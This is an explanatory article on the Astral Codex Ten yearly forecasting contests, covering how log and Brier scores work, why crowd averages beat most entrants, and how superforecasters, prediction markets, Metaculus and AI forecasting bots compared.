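# Crowds, superforecasters and individual forecasters in the Astral Codex Ten prediction contests

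## What are the ACX contests, and how are forecasts scored?

Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog by Scott Alexander, has held a forecasting contest for its readers every year since 2022. Entrants assign a probability to each of several dozen questions about the coming year, such as whether Russia will invade Ukraine or whether the Dow will end the year above 35,000. After the year ends, the organisers score those probabilities against what happened. Alexander has published a full comparison of individuals, experts and crowds for two of the contests. A plain average of everyone's forecasts outscored 84% of individual entrants in 2022 (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) and 95% in 2023 (Astral Codex Ten, *Who Predicted 2023?*, 2024).

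The contest grew out of yearly predictions that Alexander, the Future Perfect team at Vox and the columnist Matt Yglesias each published and later graded in their own way. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, wanted a shared list of events on which people could compete. Marks ran the first contest with Eric Neyman, a Columbia graduate student who worked on ways to elicit and combine knowledge.

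The three organisers hoped to replicate older findings. They wanted to test whether "superforecasters", people whom earlier tournaments singled out as unusually accurate, keep beating everyone else, and whether the average of a crowd's forecasts beats most of its members. They also wanted to test whether individuals are beaten by prediction markets, sites where people bet on events so that the price serves as a probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's group had studied such questions much more formally years before, and Alexander called his own version an "amateurish retreading" of that work.

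### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 contest closed at noon on 14 February. Entrants could research each question for at most five minutes and were not allowed to look at prediction markets. They could see Alexander's probability for each event, and Marks used it for any question they left blank. Alexander said most people answered every question, but seeing his forecasts could still have pulled their answers toward his. The 508 entries were therefore not fully independent, which matters for any claim about the wisdom of that crowd.

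In 2023 Alexander split the contest in two. Blind Mode kept the five-minute limit and barred entrants from looking at prediction markets or other people's answers. Full Mode had no restrictions. Alexander opened it on Astral Codex Ten by releasing all 3,295 Blind Mode entries, which people could average or reweight. Full Mode entrants also had three more weeks of news. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) left all decisions about outcomes to Alexander and required him to remove any question that events settled before the deadline.

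The 2023 rules also let entrants skip questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*, Alexander promised an average score on each skipped question to anyone who answered at least a quarter of the list. One Astral Codex Ten commenter objected that entrants would benefit from skipping any question on which they expected to do worse than average, and suggested a score nearer the 40th percentile. Another commenter calculated that 51% of entrants answered all fifty questions anyway. The best of them came eighth in Blind Mode, so everyone who finished higher had skipped at least one.

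Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts without betting, has hosted the contest since 2024. Under the rules in its *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), Metaculus took a snapshot of all forecasts on 21 January and hid its combined forecast until February. It then added up each entrant's peer scores, which measure how much better or worse the entrant did on each question than the others who answered it.

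Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) raised the prize pool from $2,500 to $10,000, and Alexander invited forecasting bots to compete. In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), he wrote that he had also hoped to make a fair comparison with the betting site Polymarket but did not get round to it. In the same post, he put off naming the 2024 winners because of unspecified "complications" at Metaculus. For 2026, readers suggested all the questions, and the forecasts standing on 17 January decide the ranking, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026).

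| Contest | Entrants | Questions | Deadline | Research and information allowed | Scoring rule | Comparison published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 508 | 71 | 14 February | Five minutes per question; no markets; Alexander's forecasts visible | Log score | Individuals, superforecasters, crowd averages, markets |
| 2023, Blind Mode | 3,295 | 50 | 10 January | Five minutes per question; no markets or other entries | Metaculus scoring function | As in 2022, with both modes lumped together |
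| 2023, Full Mode | 460 | 50 | 1 February | Anything, including all Blind Mode entries | Metaculus scoring function | As above |
| 2024 | 2,087, by one entrant's count | 42 | 21 January | No stated limit; Metaculus's combined forecast hidden | Sum of peer scores | None, only rankings |
| 2025 | 2,975 | 36 | 31 January | No stated limit; bots invited | Set by Metaculus | None, only the top five and the best bots |
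| 2026 | Not yet announced | Suggested by readers | 17 January | No stated limit; bots invited | Set by Metaculus | Results not yet due |

Some of these counts differ from figures given elsewhere. The smallest difference is for 2022, for which Marks announced 74 events and Alexander later wrote of 71.

Alexander reports a total of 4,215 participants across both modes in 2023, but the separate counts, 3,295 for one mode and 460 for Full Mode, add up to 3,755. He probably counted Full Mode twice, since adding another 460 gives exactly 4,215. A reader who offered to email everyone their score had about 3,700 messages ready to send, which fits the lower total. The 3,755 total counts entries rather than people, since one person could enter both modes.

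The gap for 2025 is larger. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) that the winner came first out of 2,975, while an entrant reported placing 218th out of 4,557 in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*. People can keep forecasting the questions on Metaculus all year. In 2026, those late forecasts count for the site's leaderboards but not for the contest. If 2025 worked the same way, latecomers would explain the larger number. The 2,087 for 2024 comes from the same entrant's page and may be too high for the same reason.

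### The log score and the Brier score

Bloggers who grade their own predictions usually check calibration, such as whether about 60% of the events they gave a 60% chance happened. Marks explains that this test is too weak, because someone who picks a team at random before every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning will end the season almost perfectly calibrated without helping anyone predict who will win. A scoring rule avoids this by giving every forecast a number that depends on both calibration and how informative the forecast is.

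The organisers used the log score in 2022. The score on each question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the entrant gave to what happened, and the contest score is the sum over all questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Forecasters more often quote the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

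If an entrant forecasts 80% and the event happens, the log score is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, and the Brier score is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If the event does not happen, the log score is −ln(0.2), or 1.61, because the entrant gave the true outcome only a 20% chance, and the Brier score is 0.8², or 0.64.

| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
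|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

The bottom row shows where the rules differ. Going from 80% to 99% on an event that fails to happen makes the Brier score about half as large again, but it nearly triples the log score. Lower scores are better under both rules. Suppose a forecaster faces a long run of events that each have a true chance of 80%. The average log score is 0.50 for saying 80% every time, 0.69 for saying 50%, and 0.93 for saying 99%. The Brier averages are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.20. Reporting the true chance gives the best average under both rules. But someone who leans the right way and is badly overconfident does worse under the log score than someone who knows nothing and says 50%, and better under the Brier score.

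The choice of scoring rule can therefore change how entrants rank, and in 2023 entrants did not know which rule would apply. Alexander had said only that it would "probably" be the Brier score. Neyman instead used what Alexander calls the Metaculus scoring function, on which higher is better and the median entrant gets 0. Metaculus has several scoring functions and Alexander did not specify which one he meant, so nobody can confidently convert a 2023 score back into probabilities, and the 2023 scores are harder to interpret than those from 2022.

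### What the 2022 scores mean

Answering 50% to every question scored 40.21 points in 2022. Each 50% answer adds 0.693 points, so the total corresponds to 58 questions. In a footnote, Alexander instead gives 61, the number of questions for which the organisers had market prices. Three of the 61 may have gone unscored, since the same post describes arguments over whether Nancy Pelosi had announced her retirement and whether the Biden administration had set a new social cost of carbon.

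The winner scored 25.68, roughly the total penalty for giving a 65% probability to what happened on every question. The figure is 64% if the score is averaged over 58 questions (0.44 each) and 66% if it is averaged over 61.

The best score among the 508 people sounds modest because the log score penalizes misses heavily. An entrant who gave 90% to one side of all 58 questions and was wrong on nine would have scored 25.9, about the same as the winner.

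Percentiles don't show how far apart scores are. A percentile is the share of entrants that a forecast outscored, so first place looks the same whether the winner led by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. In 2022, 89% of entrants scored between the always-50% strategy and the winner, a range of 14.5 points, or about 0.16 points per percentile on average. Raising a single forecast from 70% to 85% on an event that then happened adds 0.19 points. When the organisers corrected a few disputed outcomes, some entrants moved by several places, and a small number who had been very confident on those questions moved by a few dozen.

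Judging by one entrant's record, the later contests look similar. The entrant, who writes Entropic Thoughts, had an average Brier score of 0.21 in both 2024 and 2025, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. He ranked 138th and 218th respectively on lists of thousands, roughly the top 7% and the top 5%.

Ranks have a big advantage over raw scores because a few terrible entries cannot distort them. In the raw 2022 scores, liberals beat conservatives and older people beat younger ones. Neyman argued that a few extreme scores caused these differences, and both disappeared when he and his colleagues compared percentiles instead.

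### Why always saying 50% looked bad in 2022 and average in 2023

In 2022, a strategy of answering 50% to every question ranked at the 11th percentile. A year later, Alexander wrote that it would have done "very slightly better" than average. The first result is a rank and the second is a comparison with the mean score, so the two are compatible.

The wording of the second has caused some confusion. Alexander seems to have first compared the strategy with "our average participant", then struck that out and written "someone who got the mean on each question". Plain-text copies of the post lose the strikethrough and run the two phrases together. Several readers thought he meant that the median entrant had done worse than chance, and tried to explain why, but the corrected sentence doesn't mean that.

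A few confident errors can make the mean score worse than the score for saying 50%, even when most entrants do better than that. For example, nine of ten entrants might give a 30% chance to an event that does not happen, while the tenth gives it 99%. Under the log score, the nine score 0.36 each and the tenth scores 4.61. Their mean is 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 for saying 50%, although nine of the ten did better than 0.69.

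The 2023 scores have a long tail of bad results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 322*, Alexander gives the best score as 0.275 and the worst as −2.185, about eight times as far from zero. Some of the bad scores may have come from deliberate gambles on first place. One reader noticed a fair number of entries made up entirely of 1% and 99% answers, the lowest and highest the form allowed, and such entries usually finish near the bottom.

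The 2022 rules probably also made the 50% strategy look worse. Every entrant that year could see a sensible forecast. Alexander's own entry finished at the 54th percentile, and a blank form would have finished there too, far above an entry of 50% on every question.

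## How many individuals did the crowd beat, and why?

About 80 of the 508 entrants beat the plain average of all entries in 2022, and fewer than 200 of roughly 3,755 entries beat it in 2023.

| Forecast | Percentile in 2022 | Percentile in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Neyman's adjusted average | 85th | Not reported |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th (mostly Manifold) | 89th (Manifold only) |
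| Metaculus | Not reported | 99.5th |

For 2025, the nearest equivalent is one entrant's comparison of his own score with the community's. He reports on his blog, Entropic Thoughts, that the Metaculus community forecast had a Brier score of 0.17 on the 32 yes-or-no questions with a clear outcome, while he scored 0.21 and placed 218th. The community also beat him in another 2025 Metaculus contest, run with Vox on easier questions, scoring about 0.07 to his 0.12, although he placed 39th of 2,983.

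He doesn't give a date for the community forecasts behind the 0.17. Metaculus's community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and its users could keep updating after the contest deadline of 31 January. If he used community forecasts from later in the year, the community had news that the contest entries lacked, and part of its lead comes from that. The 0.17 is therefore weaker evidence than the percentiles for 2022 and 2023.

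### Why an average beats most of the people in it

Part of the crowd's advantage is arithmetic. On any question, the squared error of the crowd's average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from that average.

Suppose three people give 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The crowd's forecast is their average, 60%. Two forecasts are 30 points away from it and the third matches it, so the spread is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3, or 0.06. The crowd's squared error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. If all three had said 60%, the spread would have been zero and the crowd would have done exactly as well as its members.

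The log score doesn't split up as neatly, but the average forecast still can't score worse than the individuals do on average. In the same example, the crowd scores 0.51 and the three individuals average 0.61.

This doesn't guarantee that the crowd will beat most individuals. The person who said 90% beat the crowd, and the person who said 60% tied with it. The mean score is also easy to beat, because a few terrible entries make it worse. On the 2022 questions that had market prices, the mean entrant score was 35.71 points (lower is better). That would have ranked around the 34th percentile, so the arithmetic guaranteed only that the crowd would beat about a third of the entrants. The crowd scored 31.95 and beat 84% of them.

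The rest comes from adding up many questions. Suppose two people forecast two events, and both events happen:

| | First event | Second event | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0.32 |

The average is not the best forecast on either question, but it wins overall because A and B each make one large mistake. If A had said 90% both times, A would have scored 0.02 and easily beaten the average. So the crowd ranks higher when different people are right on different questions than when the same few people are right nearly every time. Very few people are right that consistently over 50 or 70 questions about politics, markets and technology.

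The 2025 report is consistent with this. The Entropic Thoughts author was closer to the truth than the community on 13 of the 32 questions, not far from half. But he lost badly on four, including one where he was confident that the US government would not release more Epstein documents, and won by a similar margin on only three.

### Why 3,300 people are barely better than 500

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that averaging cancels out independent errors but helps less when people tend to be wrong in the same direction. In 2022 the entrants' average gave an 86% chance that the Democrats would lose both the House and the Senate, but they kept the Senate. Adding a thousand more readers with the same view of the midterms would not have changed the average.

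There is a formula for this. If each person's error has variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r, the error of an average of n people has variance

rs² + (1 − r)s²/n.

Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. The table shows the variance as a share of one person's variance, using r = 0.3 as an example.

| People averaged | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.3) |
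|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 150 | 0.0067 | 0.3047 |
| 508 | 0.0020 | 0.3014 |
| 3,300 | 0.0003 | 0.3002 |

When forecasters' errors are partly shared, a crowd of ten gets 90% of the improvement possible from adding people. Going from 508 people to 3,300 reduces the variance of the crowd's error by only 0.4%. Even if the correlation between forecasters' errors (r) were only 0.05, the variance would fall by about 3%. Crowd size therefore explains almost none of the rise from the 84th percentile to the 95th.

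A better explanation is probably that the 2022 entrants could see Alexander's forecasts, which Marks also used to fill in blank answers, so Alexander's mistakes carried over into the average. The clearest example is a question about whether Manifold, a play-money betting site, would still be active at the end of 2022. Alexander gave it 30%, and many entrants kept that number. The entrants' average was 37%, the market price was 91%, and Manifold survived. Visible forecasts also gave weak entrants decent answers to copy, so the average beat fewer of them.

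Blind Mode removed this anchor in 2023, and Alexander rose to the 88th percentile. He had finished at the 54th in 2022 and complained that everyone else could build on his numbers that year. His improvement is consistent with the explanation, but he is only one person, and he may simply have had a better year.

The 2023 rule that gave entrants an average score on skipped questions may also have helped the crowd. Its forecast on each question was the average from people who had chosen to answer, and skipping pulled individuals' total scores toward the middle, making them easier for a good crowd forecast to beat.

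A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether the new scoring function had made the average harder to beat. Alexander didn't specify the function, so this is hard to rule out. If it was one of Metaculus's rescaled log scores, it would have ranked people who answered every question in much the same order as the 2022 rule did.

Luck could also account for much of the difference. In 2022, the 84th and 95th percentiles were only about 1.5 points apart over 58 questions. A forecaster could have closed that gap by giving what actually happened a 61.6% chance instead of 60% on every question. A different list of questions could easily have moved the average that far, so two contests are not enough to show that crowds got better.

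### Extremizing, and what Neyman's method added

In 2022, Neyman tried to improve on the plain average with a method he described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*. He first took the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. For forecasts of 90% and 50%, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or 75%, while the plain average is 70%.

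He then extremized the result, which usually means pushing it away from 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, each learns a different fact pointing toward an event, and each arrives at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would be more confident. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the two facts are independent, knowing both squares the odds to 5.44, or about 84%. If both people had learned the same fact, 70% would be right.

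The right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share. Neyman started from a factor of 1.55, which had worked best on Metaculus data. Raising the odds to that power turns 70% into 79%. He then made a rough adjustment to extremize less where entrants agreed, since they were probably relying on the same information.

Neyman also pushed the forecasts away from Alexander's number rather than away from 50%, because every entrant had seen that number and it would otherwise get too much weight in the average. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this mattered most on the question of whether inflation would be under 3%. Alexander said 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the entrants' average was 51%, which in effect divided his odds by 3.8. Raising 3.8 to the power 1.55 gives about 8, and dividing his odds by 8 gives 33%, close to Neyman's published figure of 35%.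 Inflation stayed above 3%, so the adjustment helped.

Neyman's method made the crowd's forecast worse when most of the crowd was wrong. On whether the Democrats would lose at least two Senate seats, the average forecast was 81%, and the method raised it to 87%. They didn't lose two seats, and the adjustment hurt accuracy more on that question than it had helped on inflation.

On all the questions with market prices, Neyman's method scored 31.77 and placed at the 85th percentile, while the plain average scored 31.95 and placed at the 84th. On the full list of scored questions, his method reached the 88th percentile and the plain average stayed at the 84th. Neyman had warned in advance that luck would largely decide which method did better, because most methods produce similar numbers and there were few questions. The results give little reason to prefer or reject his method.

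### Markets and Metaculus

Prediction markets beat 506 of the 508 entrants in 2022. Their score of 26.59 was far better than the crowd's 31.95 and close to the winner's 25.68. Alexander had not expected the markets to do so well. In March 2022 he wrote that most of the Manifold markets had only one or two bets and were "wildly off everyone else's guesses", and that the comparison would not be a fair test of anything.

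After the results came in, he objected that it had been unfair to the entrants, who could spend only five minutes on each question while bettors could research for as long as they liked. Marks and Neyman replied that the markets were also at a disadvantage, since most had fewer than ten participants. They thought the most likely reason for the markets' success was that only knowledgeable people bet on a given question, whereas the contest encouraged entrants to answer every question.

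Both explanations are plausible, and the 2022 results can't distinguish between them. The 99.5th percentile also rests on less evidence than it appears to. Two closely related questions about the Senate supplied 1.55 points of the markets' 5.36-point lead over the crowd. At least one of the prices was partly guesswork. For unemployment, Marks combined the price from a Manifold market that had five bettors with a price for a different threshold, which he converted himself.

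The 2023 contest offered a better test because Manifold opened a market on each of the fifty questions. The markets had between 80 and 1,500 participants, averaging about 150. Manifold finished at the 89th percentile, behind the plain average. Alexander noted that this was worse than taking the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants. He wrote that "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value!" and asked someone to check.

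One commenter on Astral Codex Ten made the comparison using Manifold's prices at the Blind Mode deadline and got a different order from Alexander's. The median of all entrants came first, Manifold a close second and the plain average last. The median beat Manifold by less than 0.7 points on the log score over the whole contest, which is too small to mean much. Alexander had used a figure between Manifold's January and February scores. The extra weeks should have helped Manifold, so the difference in timing doesn't explain why it did worse in his comparison. The commenter couldn't explain the discrepancy either, and until someone does, the claim that Manifold did worse than a plain average is shaky.

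Another commenter accepted Alexander's result and blamed large bettors. One user once owned most of the "yes" shares on a question and pushed the price to around 90%, but the event did not happen. A plain average would have counted that person's forecast as one among thousands. The writer of a question page on Manifold said instead that the site was much smaller at the start of 2023 and had become more accurate since. Bettors on that page still gave Manifold only an 18% chance of beating Metaculus in the 2024 contest. Alexander never published a comparison that would settle the bet.

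Metaculus reached the 99.5th percentile in 2023, and only a few individuals did better. It asks people for probabilities, gives more weight to those with good records, and extremizes the result. But its users had unlimited research time and could choose their questions, while most entries in the plain average came from people with five minutes per question. The gap between the plain average, at the 95th percentile, and Metaculus therefore doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

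It's unclear how much the extra time helped. Alexander found almost the same median score in Blind Mode and Full Mode, which suggests that unlimited research did little for the typical entrant. But the 2023 scoring function defined the median as 0, so if Neyman scored the two modes separately, the medians would have matched however much the research helped.

A much larger study by Atanasov and colleagues used data from a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. It compared markets with "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and an algorithm combines them. The two were statistically tied, and the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system. In a randomized comparison with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, markets with an automated trader always ready to buy or sell were also more accurate than those where people could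 trade only with each other, especially when few people took part. Metaculus's win over Manifold in 2023 may therefore reflect the two sites' users and rules at the time more than any general weakness of betting.

Alexander went further, and his main conclusion from 2023 was that Metaculus beats prediction markets, superforecasters and the wisdom of crowds. He thought the others were useful mainly because they are faster and easier to consult. He had also meant to show that Metaculus usually beats Polymarket, but he never made the comparison.

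## How did superforecasters and AI entrants do?

The median superforecaster beat 84% of entrants in 2022 but only 70% in 2023. The average of the superforecasters' answers did much better than the median superforecaster in both years. Nobody has published superforecaster results for the later contests. Two bots finished in the top eleven in 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters who entered | 12 | 56 |
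| Median superforecaster | 84th percentile | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | Between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | Not reported | 98th |

### Where the label comes from

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he wondered what "expert" could mean if they did (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). His Good Judgment Project later competed in the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. Each year it called roughly the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams.

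Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, now owns the word "superforecaster" as a trademark. According to its head, Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, people must forecast at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider certifying them.

The contest used the label more loosely. In 2022 Alexander described the twelve superforecasters as some of "Tetlock's picks". The 56 in 2023 had been "previously declared" superforecasters, usually because they had done very well in an earlier tournament. Astral Codex Ten doesn't specify which tournaments counted.

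Hatch would probably reject the looser use of "superforecaster". He says that even Metaculus's professional forecasters are not superforecasters, and he describes superforecasting as a team process in which the useful forecast comes from combining the forecasts of many trained people. The median superforecaster's rank reflects one person working alone, often for five minutes per question, so it is weak evidence of how Good Judgment's teams would have done.

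### Why the median fell from the 84th percentile to the 70th

Twelve people are too few to estimate a median precisely. Suppose superforecasters' results were spread evenly between the 40th and 100th percentiles in both years, so that the true median was the 70th. The median of a random twelve would then have a standard error of about 8 percentile points, and the median of 56 about 4. The two medians would differ by 14 points or more about one time in ten by chance alone. If the real spread was wider, gaps of that size would be more common.

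That calculation treats superforecasters' results as independent, but they aren't, because all of them answer the same questions and some events surprise nearly everyone with good judgment. Bitcoin began 2023 at around $16,500 and ended it at $43,000. Alexander found that good forecasters were more likely than bad ones to expect a rise, but less likely to expect such a large one. A question like that lowers most superforecasters' scores at once, and having 56 of them instead of 12 doesn't reduce the effect.

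Looser labelling probably explains at most part of the drop. By definition, 70% of all entrants finish below the 70th percentile. If 30% of genuine superforecasters also finish below it, half of the 56 would have to be no better than ordinary entrants for the group's median to fall to the 70th percentile. That seems like too many, since most of the 56 had done very well in an earlier tournament.

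The five-minute limit can't explain the drop by itself, because it applied to everyone in 2022 too. It may explain why superforecasters didn't have a bigger lead in either year, since it left too little time for most of the research a careful forecaster would do. Alexander gave no separate figure for superforecasters who chose Full Mode in 2023, which had no time limit.

The 2023 rule on skipped questions may also have affected the results, since it moved good forecasters who skipped many questions toward the middle of the ranking.

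The published figures therefore show that the time limit wasn't the only cause, but they can't separate the effects of sampling luck, unlucky questions, looser labelling and the skipping rule. The most useful missing figures are the scores, in each year, of the superforecasters who entered both times. Comparing the same people would remove the differences in labelling and in who entered, leaving differences in the rules and the questions.

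### How 12 people beat 508

Only about 15 people beat the average of the twelve superforecasters in 2022, compared with about 80 who beat the average of all entrants.

The earlier formula for partly shared errors explains how such a small group could win. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging all 508 entrants leaves 30.1% of one ordinary entrant's error variance, while averaging twelve superforecasters leaves 35.8% of one superforecaster's. The superforecasters' average is therefore more accurate if their individual error variance is below about 84% (0.301/0.358) of an ordinary entrant's, which means a typical error more than about 8% smaller.

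The table shows the highest error variance a superforecaster can have, as a share of an ordinary entrant's, for the small group to win. This threshold depends heavily on how much people's errors overlap.

| Correlation between errors | 12 against 508 (2022) | 56 against 3,755 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 98% |

If errors were independent, the twelve would have needed to be almost impossibly good. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, the 56 superforecasters in 2023 needed only a slight edge over ordinary entrants.

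The table uses the same error correlation for superforecasters as for other entrants. The correlation may be higher among superforecasters, since many of them learned the same methods and may follow the same sources. If it were 0.4 among superforecasters and 0.3 among other entrants, the 2022 threshold would fall from 84% to 67%.

In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) ranked people by a sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and averaged the judgments of the top five or so. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, these small groups were accurate under a wide range of conditions.

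Among forecasting bots, a team of the best also did better than a team of all of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters. The score for each yes-or-no question was 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. A 12-point gap means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did.

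Metaculus had found in the spring that teams of up to about ten bots performed about equally well and larger teams did worse. It had chosen its ten bots using questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the comparison questions.

### What selection adds to averaging

The superforecasters' average forecast ranked at the 97th percentile in 2022. That rank reflects both the selection of superforecasters and the averaging of their forecasts, so comparing it with a single person's rank mixes the two effects. The median entrant is at the 50th percentile. A typical superforecaster ranked at the 84th percentile without any averaging, and so did the average forecast of all entrants.

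In 2023, selecting superforecasters alone gave the 70th percentile, and averaging forecasts alone gave the 95th. Doing both gave somewhere between the 95th and 98th, so selection added at most three percentile points to averaging, compared with 13 in 2022.

Even comparing the two averages doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the groups also differ in size. A better test would compare the twelve superforecasters with many randomly drawn groups of twelve entrants. Astral Codex Ten released the anonymised 2022 entries, so this test is possible if the file identifies the superforecasters.

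While the second contest, in 2023, was under way, Alexander wrote that the average of the superforecasters' predictions would probably beat about 97% of entrants again. The result was close to that, which is better evidence than a pattern found only after seeing the scores.

A separate tournament also suggests that averaging forecasts can matter more than choosing among well-qualified forecasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions with known answers, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

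But both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. How much it helps to select forecasters therefore depends on who is left out. ACX entrants had volunteered to forecast dozens of events, and many probably already followed the news closely, so picking the best of them may have helped less than picking the best of the general public.

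Other ways of choosing forecasters might work too. In 2022, entrants who reported an IQ above 150 did almost as well as the superforecasters. Alexander warned that this group was small, that the result changed with the cutoff, and that self-reported IQs are unreliable. Users of LessWrong, a site that teaches a style of reasoning built around prediction, did not do significantly better than other entrants.

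### Samotsvety's 98th percentile

Alexander describes Samotsvety as a forecasting team that "usually wins these kinds of things". Its 2023 forecasts beat the average of all the other superforecasters and reached the 98th percentile, behind about 75 of the roughly 3,755 entries.

It's hard to credit this result to teamwork, because one member made the forecasts and ran them by the others, who didn't object. The result may mostly reflect one strong forecaster's skill, with colleagues available to catch obvious mistakes. The average of the other superforecasters, by contrast, combined dozens of separate judgments.

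The timing of Samotsvety's forecasts is a bigger problem. Samotsvety couldn't formally enter, for legal reasons that Alexander found satisfactory but did not describe. It sent him its forecasts later, and he took it on trust that the team had made them in January. Although there is no particular reason to doubt this, even a few weeks of extra news could have given Samotsvety a lead of three percentile points or less, so the result is weak evidence that the team was better than a plain average of superforecasters.

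### Bots in the 2025 contest and since

The bot GreeneiBot2 placed 9th of 2,975 in the 2025 contest, and another bot, metac-o1+asknews, placed 11th, according to Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus built the second bot, which gives news search results to OpenAI's o1 model and combines several of its forecasts. Alexander didn't say how many bots entered, so these two may have been the luckiest of many. In the first half of 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters still clearly beat a team of the best bots, by 18 to 20 points per question.

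By summer 2026 that lead had shrunk to the 0.26 points Wilson reports, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. AI systems then took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026). No AI had won the cup before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

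In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Hatch objected that the superforecasters' predictions were two years old and that the newer AI systems had answered entirely different questions. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

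That objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, because the professionals and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. This comparison and the Cup result are together good evidence that the best AI systems are now about as good as Metaculus's best human forecasters. Neither result measures the performance of Good Judgment's own teams, and Hatch says no leading AI lab has accepted his invitation to a direct contest.

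## Do the top entrants win by luck or by skill?

Top entrants in the ACX contests are usually much better forecasters than the average entrant, but those who finish first have also been lucky. The 2022 winner beat the prediction markets by 0.91 points. When Alexander announced the results on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that this could have been luck, because 508 entrants had 508 chances to beat the markets by coincidence. An entrant could gain 0.91 points by raising a single forecast from 40% to 99% on an event that then happened.

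One good year can't separate a lucky entrant from a skilled one. A second year helps, because skill carries over and luck doesn't.

### How the 2022 winners did in 2023

Five of the 15 best entrants of 2022 entered again in 2023. Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that they scored around the 88th percentile. He concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and finish higher than that because of luck. This is regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme result tend to score closer to average the next time because part of the first result was luck.

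A rough calculation, assuming that results follow a bell curve, illustrates how much luck this implies. The top 15 of 508 people would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the 88th percentile is about 1.2 above it. The returning winners therefore kept about half of their lead, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between one year's results and the next. Lasting differences between people would then explain about half of the variation in a single year's results, and luck the other half.

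On these assumptions, Alexander slightly underrated the winners, because the 88th percentile describes their later scores rather than their skill. Each year, some less skilled people outscore more skilled ones by luck. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who typically scores at the 88th percentile has skill at about the 95th.

The estimate of 0.5 is very uncertain, because with only five people, the result fits any correlation between about 0.2 and 0.85. Alexander also calls the percentile used for this estimate a median in one place and an average in another. The correlation is about 0.5 if that percentile is a median, but about 0.65 if it's the mean of the five percentiles, because one bad year lowers a mean percentile more than one good year can raise it.

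It also isn't clear whether the five include Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, who came 7th in 2022 and beat more than 99.9% of entrants in 2023. If they do, and the 88th-percentile figure is a mean, the other four averaged about the 85th percentile.

The five chose to come back, and nobody knows how the other ten would have done. Results might also have repeated more closely if the rules had not changed.

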